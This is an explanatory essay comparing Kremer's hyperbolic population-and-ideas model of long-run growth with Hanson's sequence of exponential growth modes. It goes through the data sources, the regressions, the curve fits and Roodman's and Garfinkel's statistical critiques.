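# Robin Hanson's growth modes compared with Michael Kremer's hyperbolic population model

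## Kremer's theory of population and ideas, and the data behind it

Robin Hanson's growth modes and Michael Kremer's hyperbolic population model are rival descriptions of how the human economy has grown since the Stone Age. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) explained the whole record with one feedback loop in which more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people, so growth speeds up continuously. A few years later Hanson, also an economist, described the same record as a handful of eras of steady growth, which he calls growth modes, separated by rare jumps to faster growth.

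Growth clearly did speed up. It is usually measured by doubling time, the number of years a quantity would take to double at its current growth rate. In the series Kremer used, the human population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 B.C., a doubling time of at least 95,000 years. Between A.D. 1 and 1600 it grew by 0.073% a year, a doubling time of about 950 years. In the 1960s it grew by 2% a year, a doubling time of 35 years. Gross world product (GWP), the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, has followed a similar path. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020).

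Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes equally long. Under hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with the size of the thing growing. The doublings get shorter, and if each takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many of them fit into a finite stretch of time, so the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. One equation covers both cases:

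growth rate = s × size^B

Here s is a constant and B is the scale effect. If B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size and growth is exponential. Any B above 0 gives hyperbolic growth, and Kremer's simple model has B equal to 1. In Hanson's account, B is roughly 0 within each era, and growth accelerates at the jumps between eras.

### From people to ideas and back

Kremer starts with a production formula:

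Y = A p^α

Y is output, A the level of technology and p the population. Land is also an input, but its amount is fixed, so Kremer sets it to one. The exponent α is below 1 (two-thirds is a reasonable value), so twice as many people on the same land produce less than twice as much. Income per person, y = A p^(α−1), therefore falls as population rises, unless technology improves.

Next comes the Malthusian condition, after the economist Thomas Malthus. Above some level of income per person, population grows, and below it population shrinks. Numbers therefore settle wherever income is back at that level, which Kremer writes as ȳ:

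p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, the outer exponent is 3, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people at the same income per person. In the simple model, population adjusts immediately.

The last part of the model explains where technology comes from. Ideas are nonrival, meaning that one farmer's use of the plough doesn't stop anyone else from using the same idea. If each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on population size, twice as many people make twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Technology then grows at the rate g p, where g is research productivity per person and p is population. As long as ideas spread between countries, even slowly, the relevant population is the world's, so a populous country need not be rich or inventive. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could draw on technologies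 from at least as many inventors.

The pieces combine in one line. The population formula makes population grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of population = g p/(1−α)

and the growth rate is proportional to the population itself.

Ronald Lee had built a similar model in 1988, in which land is fixed and population and technology each increase the other. But Lee explained invention differently, following Ester Boserup, who held that crowding forces people to adopt new methods. Kremer dropped that idea because incomes and invention rose together over most of history, and rising incomes should have eased the pressure to invent. The mathematics also differs, since growth in Lee's model, as Roodman points out, can keep accelerating forever but never reaches infinity at a finite date.

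In Kremer's version it does. Write c for g/(1−α). Then dp/dt = c p², and the solution is

p(t) = p₀/(1 − c p₀ t)

where p₀ is the starting population. The denominator reaches zero after 1/(c p₀) years. The first doubling takes half of that time, the second a quarter, and so on.

Kremer's main estimate of c is about 0.52% a year per billion people. World population in 1850 was 1.2 billion, so the model has it growing by 0.63% a year then and doubling to 2.4 billion around 1930. The actual figure for 1930 was 2.0 billion. In the model, the next two doublings take 40 and 20 years, and population becomes infinite around 2009. Starting instead from the 5.3 billion people of 1990, the same c gives a date of about 2026, because actual population had by then fallen well below the curve that began in 1850.

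### The regressions

Kremer estimated the slope using 38 figures for world population from one million B.C. to 1990. He regressed the average growth rate in each of the 37 intervals between them on the population at the start of the interval. The oldest figures are Edward Deevey's, those from 10,000 B.C. to 1900 come mostly from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History*, and the later ones come mainly from the United Nations. If technology had advanced at a steady pace regardless of population, the slope would be zero and the intercept positive. Kremer instead found a slope of 0.524, with a standard error of 0.026, and an intercept statistically indistinguishable from zero.

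| Data | Intervals | Slope (% a year per billion people) | Standard error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main series | 37 | 0.524 | 0.026 | 0.92 |
| Main series, weighted by interval length | 37 | 0.504 | 0.037 | 0.62 |
| After 200 B.C. | 27 | 0.537 | 0.033 | 0.91 |
| After 200 B.C., weighted | 27 | 0.548 | 0.038 | 0.79 |
| Even intervals of about 200 years | 11 | 1.11 | 0.155 | 0.85 |
| Deevey's estimates | 10 | 0.522 | 0.030 | 0.98 |
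| Clark's estimates | 18 | 0.497 | 0.058 | 0.82 |
| Durand's estimates | 5 | 0.816 | 0.062 | 0.98 |

R² is the share of the variation in growth rates that the line accounts for. The value of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks, because growth rates before 1700 are all tiny next to modern ones. A line that starts near zero and passes through the twentieth century will therefore have a high R² almost regardless of what happened in between. Kremer concedes that the end of the sample drives the unweighted result. The weighted version is fairer because it gives more weight to longer intervals, in which accidents average out. The slope hardly changes, but R² drops to 0.62.

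The line's early errors are large in proportional terms. In 5000 B.C., with five million people alive, it implies growth of 0.0026% a year, but Kremer's own table gives 0.034% for the following thousand years, thirteen times as high. Growth also slowed over a long period in which population was larger, contrary to the theory. Population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 500 B.C., starting from 50 million people, but by only 0.04% a year between 200 B.C. and A.D. 800, when there were three or four times as many. Kremer treats such episodes as noise around a longer-term trend and attributes some of them to wars and plagues. The Mongol conquests cut China's population from 115 million to 86 million, and the Black Death killed a third of Europe's.

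The slope of 1.11 on even intervals is less anomalous than it seems, because an accelerating population's growth rate rises considerably over 200 years. Average growth across the interval therefore exceeds the rate at its start, which makes the regression slope steeper.

Any two series that both climb can correlate by accident, so Kremer tested whether the regression's errors return to zero or drift away from it. They return, but the result only narrowly passes the 1% threshold, with a test statistic of −4.25 against −4.23. The calendar year also climbs, yet it explains almost nothing when it replaces population in the regression. The ancient population figures are rough, but random errors in them bias the results against the theory. An undercount in one period makes growth into the next look too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly.

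### Regions that the sea cut off

Many explanations can fit the single history of world population. Kremer's other test compares separate regions. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 B.C., rising seas flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If the regions started with similar technology and with populations in proportion to their land, the larger ones would have had more inventors and should have had more advanced technology when Columbus's voyage restored contact.

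| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |

The regions rank by technology in the order the theory predicts. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and fire-making, and at some point they lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated the island. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance that the four inhabited regions would rank in the same order by technology as by land area would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island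 included.

This evidence is suggestive and probably the best there is for the claim that population causes invention, because it does not depend on the shape of a curve through time. But it is only one ranking of four or five places. A large landmass also has more kinds of wild plants and animals to domesticate, and with so few cases, we cannot separate the effect of that advantage from the effect of having more inventors.

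The model predicts the order of the regions' population densities better than the densities themselves. Kremer chose the value of c that takes the Old World from its density in 10,000 B.C. to 4.85 people per square kilometre in 1500, then applied it to the other regions. This gives 0.034 for mainland Australia and 0.031 for Tasmania, both tolerably close to the actual figures, but 0.056 for the Americas, less than a sixth of the actual figure. Kremer suggests several adjustments. If the world population in 10,000 B.C. was ten million instead of four million, and sub-Saharan Africa is treated as a separate region, the prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2.

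The calibration also requires c to be 3.35% per billion people, more than six times the regression slope. With that value, the formula predicts that the Old World's population would become infinite around 1573. Kremer calls the assumptions behind the calibration heroic, and it seems best to give the ranking more weight than the calibrated numbers.

### Foraging, farming and industry on one curve

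Kremer's account gives no special status to the invention of farming or the industrial revolution, the two points at which histories of the very long run usually divide. Farming raised the level of technology, A, as did the wheel, the compass and iron tools. Each let the land support more people, who then invented more. Population grew slowly in the foraging era because only a few million people were alive to invent things, and quickly in the industrial era because there were a billion or more. Kremer objects to models in which an economy either stagnates or grows steadily, because they classify most of history as stagnation, including the periods that produced Euclid's work and the plough.

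Kremer looked for breaks with a standard test of whether two separate lines, one before a given date and one after, fit much better than a single line. The test shows no break at 1800 in the full series, but it does show one if the series stops in 1960, before population growth began to slow. Kremer finds such a break plausible, since social and economic changes may have raised g, or several related inventions may have arrived together, each making the next easier. In a footnote, he makes the same suggestion about farming in the Americas.

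These concessions bring Kremer's theory closer to Hanson's than it first appears, because a sudden rise in g is a jump of the kind Hanson describes. The two accounts still differ about the time between jumps, when the growth rate keeps rising in Kremer's model but stays constant in Hanson's.

### The missed date and the demographic transition

The hyperbolic population curve predates the economic theory. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), who all worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, fitted one in *Doomsday* to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that creatures able to communicate can cooperate against nature, so a larger population helps their growth, whereas it would hinder the growth of other animals. Their fitted formula was population = 179 billion divided by (years left)^0.99, where "years left" is the time until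 the formula's population becomes infinite, at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The paper's title gives the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke and was von Foerster's birthday.

The formula did well for three decades. For 1990 it gives 5.0 billion people, and Kremer's table has 5.3 billion. After that it quickly failed. World population reached 8 billion on 15 November 2022, according to the United Nations' *Our growing population*, but the formula gives about 45 billion for that day. The formula's predicted date has now passed. United Nations projections, as tabulated in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), give a population of 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026, growing by 0.83% a year, a doubling time of 84 years. On Kremer's regression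 line, a population of that size would grow by 4.3% a year and double every 16 years.

Kremer's simple model fails here in the same way, but the full model in the same paper does not, because it handles the Malthusian step differently. In the full model, population responds to income at a limited speed. At low incomes, people who become richer have more surviving children, but past some level of income they have fewer. Kremer did not derive this pattern, but the evidence on fertility supports it, and economists already had several explanations, including that parents give up more earnings for time spent raising children when wages are higher.

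As population grows, technology advances faster. Population would have to grow faster too to keep income per person level, but it does so only when income is somewhat higher, so income creeps upward. Eventually technology advances faster than population can grow, even at the top of the hump. Income then rises faster, birth rates fall, and population growth slows. This fall in birth rates as incomes rise is called the demographic transition. It breaks the link from more output to more people, so the acceleration ends even without famine or a shortage of land.

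It is debatable how much credit the theory deserves for predicting the slowdown, because the population growth rate had peaked in the 1960s and the decline was already in the data by 1993. Still, the theory gives a reason why prosperity should end hyperbolic growth, and later events have been consistent with it. The United Nations put global fertility at 2.3 births per woman in 2024, one fewer than in 1990, and expects world population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

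### A research equation for both periods

Population was only half of the trouble with the recent past. If technology grows at the rate g p, its growth rate should have doubled when world population doubled after the Second World War, and productivity growth in the rich countries showed no such rise. Charles Jones, another growth economist, had made this objection in 1992 and proposed a more flexible equation, which Kremer extended:

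yearly addition to A = g p^ψ A^φ

The exponent ψ determines how much research increases with population, and φ determines how much existing technology helps produce new technology. Both equal 1 in the simple model. If φ is below 1, a constant number of researchers improves technology by a smaller percentage each year.

Under the Malthusian condition, the growth rate of population is then proportional to p raised to the power B, where the scale effect B equals ψ − (1−α)(1−φ). When Kremer estimated B from the data, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether the series stopped in 1960. A value near 1 is a fair reading of these estimates, though Kremer warns that the data do not determine B precisely.

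A value of B near 1 does not by itself show that population affects technological growth. The ancient record would look the same if ψ were 0 and φ about 4, so that growth depended on the existing level of technology and not on population. Kremer rules this out with modern data. Technology roughly doubled in the postwar decades, and with φ at 4 its growth rate would have risen eightfold, which did not happen.

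Kremer needed a second condition to find both exponents, and he took it from present-day growth rates. When population grows at a steady rate n regardless of output, technology growth in the flexible equation settles at ψn/(1−φ). Kremer put technology growth at 2% a year, population growth in the main research economies at 1%, and α at two-thirds. With B set to 1 for the past, these values give φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5. With these exponents, the model produces hyperbolic growth as long as higher output raises population, and steady exponential growth once it no longer does.

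With these exponents, technology grows at twice the rate of population in the long run. Projections in Statistics Times show world population growth falling to 0.5% a year by 2046 and below zero by 2084. Taken at face value, and with research effort tied to population size as Kremer assumes, the equation implies that technology growth will slow toward 1% a year and then toward zero.

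## Hanson's curve fitting: three exponential eras

The demographic transition is also why Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to world product, the total value of output, rather than to population. Population was a fair measure of humanity's capabilities only while the Malthusian condition held. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, nobody before Hanson had studied output over so long a span.

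Hanson announced the idea in a mailing-list post, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), and revised the paper until December 2000. The detailed estimates come from the web text of May 2000. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson describes the same two fits and three growth modes (hunting, farming and industry).

### Output figures made from population figures

The data come mainly from Brad De Long, an economic historian at Berkeley. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), De Long multiplied Kremer's population figures by estimates of income per person. He used Angus Maddison's income estimates from 1820 on and inferred earlier incomes from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth was associated with $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 prices. De Long assumed that the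 same relationship held earlier, as it should if population growth depends on how far income exceeds subsistence. He therefore estimated that a population growing by 0.1% a year had about $117 more income per person than one that wasn't growing. This puts income per person at about $340 in the Stone Age and $494 in A.D. 1000.

De Long then adjusted for new goods. He estimated that about three-quarters of world spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth in income since then by four, a step he calls somewhat arbitrary. The adjustment lowers income in A.D. 1000 from $494 to $133 and raises the growth in world product between 1800 and 2000 from 59-fold to 234-fold. Hanson used the adjusted series, in which world product doubled every 15 years between 1950 and 2000, compared with about every 18 years in the unadjusted series.

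The series contains no direct evidence about output before 1820. Income per person stays between $89 and $195 from 10,000 B.C. to 1800 while population grows 225-fold, so for that period Hanson and Kremer are arguing about the shape of the same population estimates. De Long warns that the close agreement among authorities doesn't make them right, and one of them, Blaxter, puts population around 5000 B.C. at eight times the usual figure. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes the method behind all six datasets it reviews as "educated guess-work". De Long still calls his long-run numbers guesses in *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor* (2026).

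Hanson made one change to the series. He replaced Deevey's three figures for the time before 10,000 B.C., which he regarded as forty-year-old speculation from a single source, with estimates of 10,000 people at two million B.C. and half a million at 750,000 B.C., drawing on a genetic study by John Hawks and colleagues. With four million people in 10,000 B.C., the new figures imply a doubling time of about 221,000 years before 750,000 B.C. and 247,000 years after it, which is close to a constant growth rate. Deevey's figures imply doubling times of about 233,000, then 158,000, then 58,000 years, which looks like the acceleration in Kremer's theory.

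So the choice of source largely determines whether the foraging era looks like a single mode. The newer figures only weakly support steady growth. The half-million estimate applies to any time between one million and 500,000 B.C., and Hanson placed it in the middle. At the early end of that range, the doubling time would lengthen over the era from 177,000 to 330,000 years, and at the late end it would shorten from 266,000 to 163,000. The genetic data merely fail to rule out exponential growth after a population bottleneck two million years ago, according to the University of Michigan's *Study puts ‘Eve theory’ of human evolution to rest*.

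The finished series has 54 points. Only two of them fall before 10,000 B.C., and about three-quarters fall after A.D. 1.

### Four exponentials added together

Hanson's first model is a sum of exponential terms, each growing at its own constant rate. The faster terms start out smaller, so they add little to the total at first, but they eventually overtake the slower ones and dominate it. Hanson chose the sizes and rates that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of world product, so that a 10% error counts equally in 5000 B.C. and in 2000.

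The best fit with four terms has doubling times of about 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years and an average error of 1.8%. Three of the terms obviously correspond to hunting, farming and industry, but the 58-year term, which is the largest from 1730 to 1903, has no obvious interpretation. Dropping it makes the fit visibly much worse. Hanson concluded that it was there only because a plain sum switches from an 860-year doubling time to a 15-year one more quickly than growth actually changed.

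Hanson's percentages, including the 1.8%, are probably errors on the logarithmic scale. The 1.8% can't be the typical gap between the curve and world product itself, because De Long's series grows by only 17% between 200 B.C. and A.D. 500, while the farming term grows by about 75%. The curve must miss by far more than 1.8% somewhere in those centuries. The percentages are more useful for ranking Hanson's curves than for judging how closely any of them fits the data. Hanson attributes the main errors to fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, which none of the terms describes.

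### Sharp and gradual transitions

To get rid of the 58-year term, Hanson replaced the sum with a CES combination, a formula that economists use to join two inputs. CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution. If x is the old sector and y the new one, total output is

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power a controls how abruptly growth switches from the old rate to the new one. At a = 1, the formula is a plain sum. When a is very large, C equals the larger sector, so the switch is instant. As a approaches zero, the switch takes longer and longer, without limit. To combine three modes, Hanson joined hunting and farming with one power, then joined the result to industry with another.

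Differentiating the formula shows what happens in between. The growth rate of the total is a weighted average of the two sectors' growth rates:

growth of C = (1 − w) × growth of x + w × growth of y, where w = y^a/(x^a + y^a)

Each sector keeps growing at its own constant rate, and overall growth speeds up only because the weight w rises from near 0 to near 1. The CES fit, which Hanson prefers, has an average error of 1.7%.

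| Fit | Mode | Doubling time (years) | Became the largest part | Doublings of world product | Transition power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Hunting | 230,000 | start of series | 8.7 | |
| Sum | Farming | 860 | 4700 B.C. | 7.5 | |
| Sum | Unnamed | 58 | 1730 | 3.2 | |
| Sum | Industry | 15 | 1903 | over 6.3 | |
| CES | Hunting | 224,000 | start of series | 8.9 | |
| CES | Farming | 909 | 4856 B.C. | 7.6 | 2.4 |
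| CES | Industry | 6.3 | 2020 | over 9.2 | 0.094 |

Hanson (2000) explained in a mailing-list reply to the programmer Hal Finney that the doublings of world product compare world product at the end of a mode's period with what it would have been without that mode. In the CES fit, farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry grows about 140 times as fast as farming. For reference, Hanson adds an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, though brain size is not a form of world product. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years over the last 550 million years, or 16 times.

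How long does a transition take? The ratio of the new sector's weight to the old one's is (y/x)^a, which grows at a times the gap between the two growth rates. For the new sector's weight to go from 10% to 90%, this ratio must rise from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase. The time needed is therefore

ln 81 / (a × gap in growth rates)

For farming, the gap is 0.076% a year and a is 2.4, so the transition takes about 2,400 years, or 1% of the forager doubling time. For industry, the gap is 10.9% a year and a is 0.094, so the transition takes about 430 years, or roughly half the farming doubling time. Industry's transition is shorter in years, but Hanson calls it gradual because it is long compared with the doubling times before and after it. On these numbers, industry's weight passed 10% around 1806 and will reach 90% around 2234.

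This also explains how an industrial mode with a doubling time of 6.3 years can fit a century in which world product never grew that fast. Finney had objected that doubling times of 15 years or more looked far more realistic. Hanson answered that growth in the middle of the transition is only about half its eventual rate. The formula gives an average doubling time of about 16 years for 1950 to 2000, close to the 15 in De Long's series. But this also means that nobody has yet observed the 6.3-year mode on its own, and Hanson inferred its speed from how growth rose during the transition.

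The sharpness of the farming transition depends on very few figures. In De Long's series, population rises only from four to five million between 10,000 and 5000 B.C., reaches seven million by 4000 B.C. and then roughly doubles in each of the next two millennia. If Blaxter's much higher figure for 5000 B.C. were correct, the transition would look different. Hanson later moved away from the estimate. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he concedes that data on the foraging and early farming eras are poor, and he expects the two transitions to have been about equally smooth, with growth picking up from around 100,000 years ago. With the industrial transition's power of 0.094, the farming transition would take about 62,000 years instead of 2,400.

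### What the modes might be

Hanson reads the powers as evidence of how the old and new economies interacted. He takes a = 1, a plain sum, to mean that the two economies coexist without affecting each other. When a is above 1, they substitute for each other. At a = 2.4, two sectors of size 1 combine to only 1.33, which makes sense for hunting and farming because both needed the same land and labor. When a is below 1, the economies complement each other. For example, better farming freed workers for industry, and industry's technology improved farming.

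This second reading is hard to take literally. With a power of 0.094, two sectors that would each produce 1 alone produce about 1,600 together. Working backwards from De Long's figure for 2000, the industrial sector of 1800 would on its own have produced roughly two dollars' worth of goods a year, in a world economy of $175 billion. Finney asked whether agriculture still outproduced industry in 2000, since in the fit the new part overtakes the old only around 2020. Hanson accepts that this date counts against equating the old mode with farming, and suggests that much of the non-farming economy must still belong to the old mode. It seems safer to treat x and y as two growth processes than as sectors with measurable output.

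If the new process existed inside the old economy before it showed up in total growth, something should have been growing at the new rate early on. Hanson found a candidate in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. The number of American engineers has doubled every ten years, and the number of important discoveries every 20. He takes this as weak evidence that the industrial mode consists of knowledge spreading through networks of specialists, whereas under farming it spread from place to place as seeds and tools. The evidence is weak because many things grow quickly while they are small, and nobody would have picked out journals without knowing which doubling time to look for.

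In *The Growth Groove Game*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson later offered guesses about what made growth speed up in each era. Foragers may have grown faster than other animals because they could pass on useful behavior through culture as well as genes. Domesticated plants and animals may have made innovations more worthwhile to share, since a better seed can open up a whole territory, while a better shoe helps only a little. Networks of farming experts, modelled on those of scientists, may have started the industrial revolution in Britain. The timing rules out some other candidates, such as writing, which appeared well after farming began.

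Hanson also has to explain why the faster modes did not begin earlier. The simplest explanation is that each needs a minimum scale, so farming may be impossible until there are enough hunters, and industry until there are enough farmers. Another is that an economy discovers the next mode by chance, and a larger economy has more chances to discover it. Either way, scale matters in Hanson's account too, but it affects only when the next mode starts.

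The fitted formula contains no such threshold. Roodman observes that a sum of exponentials implies that the growth processes behind every later revolution were already present among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. If the farming term is extended back in time, it shrinks to the output of a single person by about 24,000 B.C., and to a fraction of one person's output before that. The curves describe growth after a mode has become established and can't explain how it began.

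### Why most inventions leave the growth rate alone

Hanson does not list fire, cities, printing or electricity as separate growth modes. In an essay that Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, he argues that most big changes are part of a growth mode and help keep it going without raising its rate, and that only a handful have raised the rate.

Hanson set out the reasoning in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), starting from diminishing returns. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement to one part improves the tractor only slightly, and further improvements to the same part help less and less. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, so it should improve the most smoothly. Hanson points out that world product grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, with no visible acceleration from any particular technology.

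That explains why growth is smooth, but not why it doesn't speed up within an era. Hanson attributes the roughly constant rate to two opposing tendencies that offset each other. Innovators use up the easy ideas first, which slows growth, while a larger economy can explore more ideas at once, which speeds it up. The second tendency is Kremer's mechanism, so Hanson and Kremer disagree about how strong the first one is.

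Hanson's eras of steady growth require a precise balance in Kremer's flexible research equation. Under the Malthusian condition, the scale effect must be exactly zero. If α is two-thirds and research rises in proportion to population (ψ = 1), then φ has to be −2. Each time technology doubled, the amount that the same number of people added to it each year would have to fall to a quarter of its previous level. Growth accelerates if φ is slightly higher and slows if it is slightly lower. Hanson gives no reason why this balance should hold for farming and then again, at a very different growth rate, for industry. Roodman argues more generally that standard growth models produce steady growth only when modelers build it in by assumption.

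Still, Roodman notes that output per person in the United States has grown at a remarkably steady rate of about 1.7% a year since 1820. Economists have no simple theory of why, so the lack of an explanation is a weaker objection to Hanson than it might seem, at least for the industrial era.

### The hyperbola and the forecasts

Hanson also fitted a hyperbola to the same data. The best one reaches infinity in 2004 and has an average error of 10%, against 1.8% and 1.7% for his own curves. The comparison unfairly favors his curves because they have more adjustable parameters. A hyperbola like the one von Foerster and colleagues used has three, which are its scale, its exponent and the date at which it becomes infinite. The sum of exponentials has eight (a size and a growth rate for each of the four terms), as does the CES fit (three sizes, three rates and two powers). A curve with five more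 parameters should fit better even if history were hyperbolic with random disturbances, and Hanson does not adjust for this.

The series also runs to 2000, some three decades after population growth began to slow. Kremer's full model also departs from a simple hyperbola in those decades, so the hyperbola's poor fit there is only weak evidence against his theory. Comparing Hanson's two curves with each other is fairer, since they have the same number of parameters. The CES version's total squared error is only 8.5% smaller than the other's.

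As a better test, Hanson refitted both curves using only the figures up to 1900 and checked what they implied for the following century. World product grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The sum of exponentials gives 35-fold, which is impressive because continuing the growth rate of 1875 to 1900 would have given only about 14-fold. The CES fit gives 22-fold. Its industrial doubling time is 6.4 years, almost the same as the 6.3 years from the full data, but it puts the date at which industry overtakes the older economy at 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concludes that the model estimates growth rates more reliably than dates. The test covers only one century, and Hanson already knew how that century went when he chose the form of both curves. He also didn't run the test on the hyperbola, so it doesn't show which account forecasts better.

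The test can be extended from 2000 to 2019. The CES fit implies that world product should have grown 2.7-fold over those years, and the sum of exponentials implies about 2.4-fold. World product actually doubled, though De Long's allowance for new goods would add about 0.7% a year and raise the increase to roughly 2.3-fold. Both times, the sum of exponentials, which includes the 58-year term that Hanson could not interpret, came closer than the CES fit he prefers.

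## Statistical and archaeological tests of the two accounts

The population table that Kremer published gives some support to both accounts. In the table, population grew by 0.07% a year around 4000 B.C., when about 7 million people were alive, and by 0.06% a year around A.D. 1, when there were 170 million. If the growth rate were proportional to population, the later rate would have been 24 times the earlier one, so this period looks like Hanson's steady farming era. The period after 1500 looks like Kremer's theory. Population rose sevenfold between 1500 and 1960, and its growth rate rose eightfold, from 0.25% to 2% a year.

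The flat stretch barely affects Kremer's R² of 0.92 because the twentieth century dominates that figure. His slope gives a growth rate for 4000 B.C. that is one-nineteenth of the actual rate and a growth rate for 1960 that is about a fifth too low, but the squared error for 1960 is more than forty times as large.

Kremer answered this kind of objection by averaging growth over longer periods. Population grew by 0.037% a year between 10,000 B.C. and A.D. 1 and by 0.073% between A.D. 1 and 1600, so growth did speed up before industry. But by his own figures, the average population was about 13 times as large in the later period, while the growth rate only doubled. That implies a scale effect, B, of roughly a quarter, far below the value of 1 in his simple model.

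### Random shocks in a hyperbolic model

Roodman made the most careful statistical attempt to fit a hyperbola to the whole record. Kremer's regressions attach a separate random error to each interval. If growth depends on size, though, a plague in one century leaves a smaller economy that grows more slowly in the next, so the effects of shocks accumulate. Roodman's model therefore adds randomness at every instant:

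dY = (s Y^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is world product, and s and B have the same roles as before. The constant δ allows for steady decay or gain, dW is a tiny random shock, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman chose the square-root expression mainly because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misstate how random history was. From any starting value, the equation gives a probability for every possible level of output at every later date, and Roodman looked for the parameters that make the actual history most probable.

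Roodman also built a new series for world product, using mostly the same population figures as Kremer. He holds income per person at $400 up to 10,000 B.C. and follows Angus Maddison's estimates from A.D. 1, without De Long's allowance for new goods. He gives the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. For his preferred sample, he estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In half of his simulations starting from 2019, world product reaches infinity by 2047.

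| Series | Data after 1950 | B | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| World product from 10,000 B.C. (preferred) | Every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 |
| World product from 10,000 B.C. | Yearly | 0.43 | 2073 |
| World product from one million B.C. | Every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 |
| World product from one million B.C. | Yearly | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Population from 10,000 B.C. | Every ten years | 0.56 | 2175 |

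Errors in the ancient figures hardly change the result as long as they are all in the same direction. When Roodman scaled the figures down, by a factor of 2.7 for 10,000 B.C. and by less for later dates, B fell to 0.49. When he scaled them up, B rose to 0.62. These tests don't settle whether growth sped up within the farming era, because that depends on errors in one ancient figure relative to the next.

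The model easily outperforms constant exponential growth over the whole period. But Hanson proposed three separate growth modes, which are much harder to outperform than a single growth rate for all of history.

The model's errors also follow a pattern over time. If the model were right, each new observation would fall at a random point in the range predicted from the one before, but the observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913 sit progressively higher in their ranges, and those since 1960 sit progressively lower. A test for independence rejects the model, with a p-value of 0.007. When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, it gave about a 10% chance of world product as high as that of 1820. The 1820 level is therefore only mildly surprising, but separate growth modes would produce such long runs of unusually fast and unusually slow growth. Roodman accepts that accelerations "may be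 best seen as episodic."

Roodman's main statistical objection to Hanson is that Hanson never specifies a statistical model for the errors around his curves. Any curve fits any history if an unrestricted error term can absorb the difference. Ordinary curve fitting assumes independent errors, but Hanson describes fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, which means his errors come in long runs. Roodman's errors come in runs too, but his model is explicit enough for a test to detect this problem.

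Hanson's formula also makes output depend on the date rather than on the current state of the economy, so it has no rule for what happens after a plague halves the population.

### Where the ancient figures come from

The early population data may be too unreliable for better statistics to help. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel reports that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 B.C. ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier (Garfinkel 2020). The figures also look suspiciously regular. Kremer's table has 7, 14, 27 and 50 million people at thousand-year steps from 4000 B.C., which is close to doubling every millennium. If somebody filled in the figures with such a rule, the steady growth in Hanson's farming era is partly an artefact of that rule. Kremer had already noted that exponential interpolation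 would bias the data against his theory.

Later datasets provide little independent evidence. According to What We Owe the Future, Maddison filled gaps in his data with the same atlas Kremer used, and relied heavily on it for the period before 1500. Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman explains that the researchers who produced them copied and adjusted one another's numbers. HYDE, a database that climate researchers use, gives uncertainties of plus or minus 25% for 1700, 75% for A.D. 1 and 100% for 10,000 B.C.

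The population figures for the foraging era are less reliable. Hanson's estimate of half a million people in 750,000 B.C. traces back to a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the paper's figures for population density and land area and got 9.65 million, and Weiss readily assumed that the paper contains an error. The higher figure is more than twice Kremer's estimate for 10,000 B.C.

Hanson's other early figure, 10,000 people at two million B.C., comes from genetic evidence about the breeding population from which modern people descend, so it may leave out many others who were alive. A commenter on Garfinkel's review pointed out that genetic estimates can even fall while the total population rises, for example when a fast-growing tribe wipes out and replaces a distant one. Without these two figures, Hanson's data contain no evidence that growth was steady during the foraging era.

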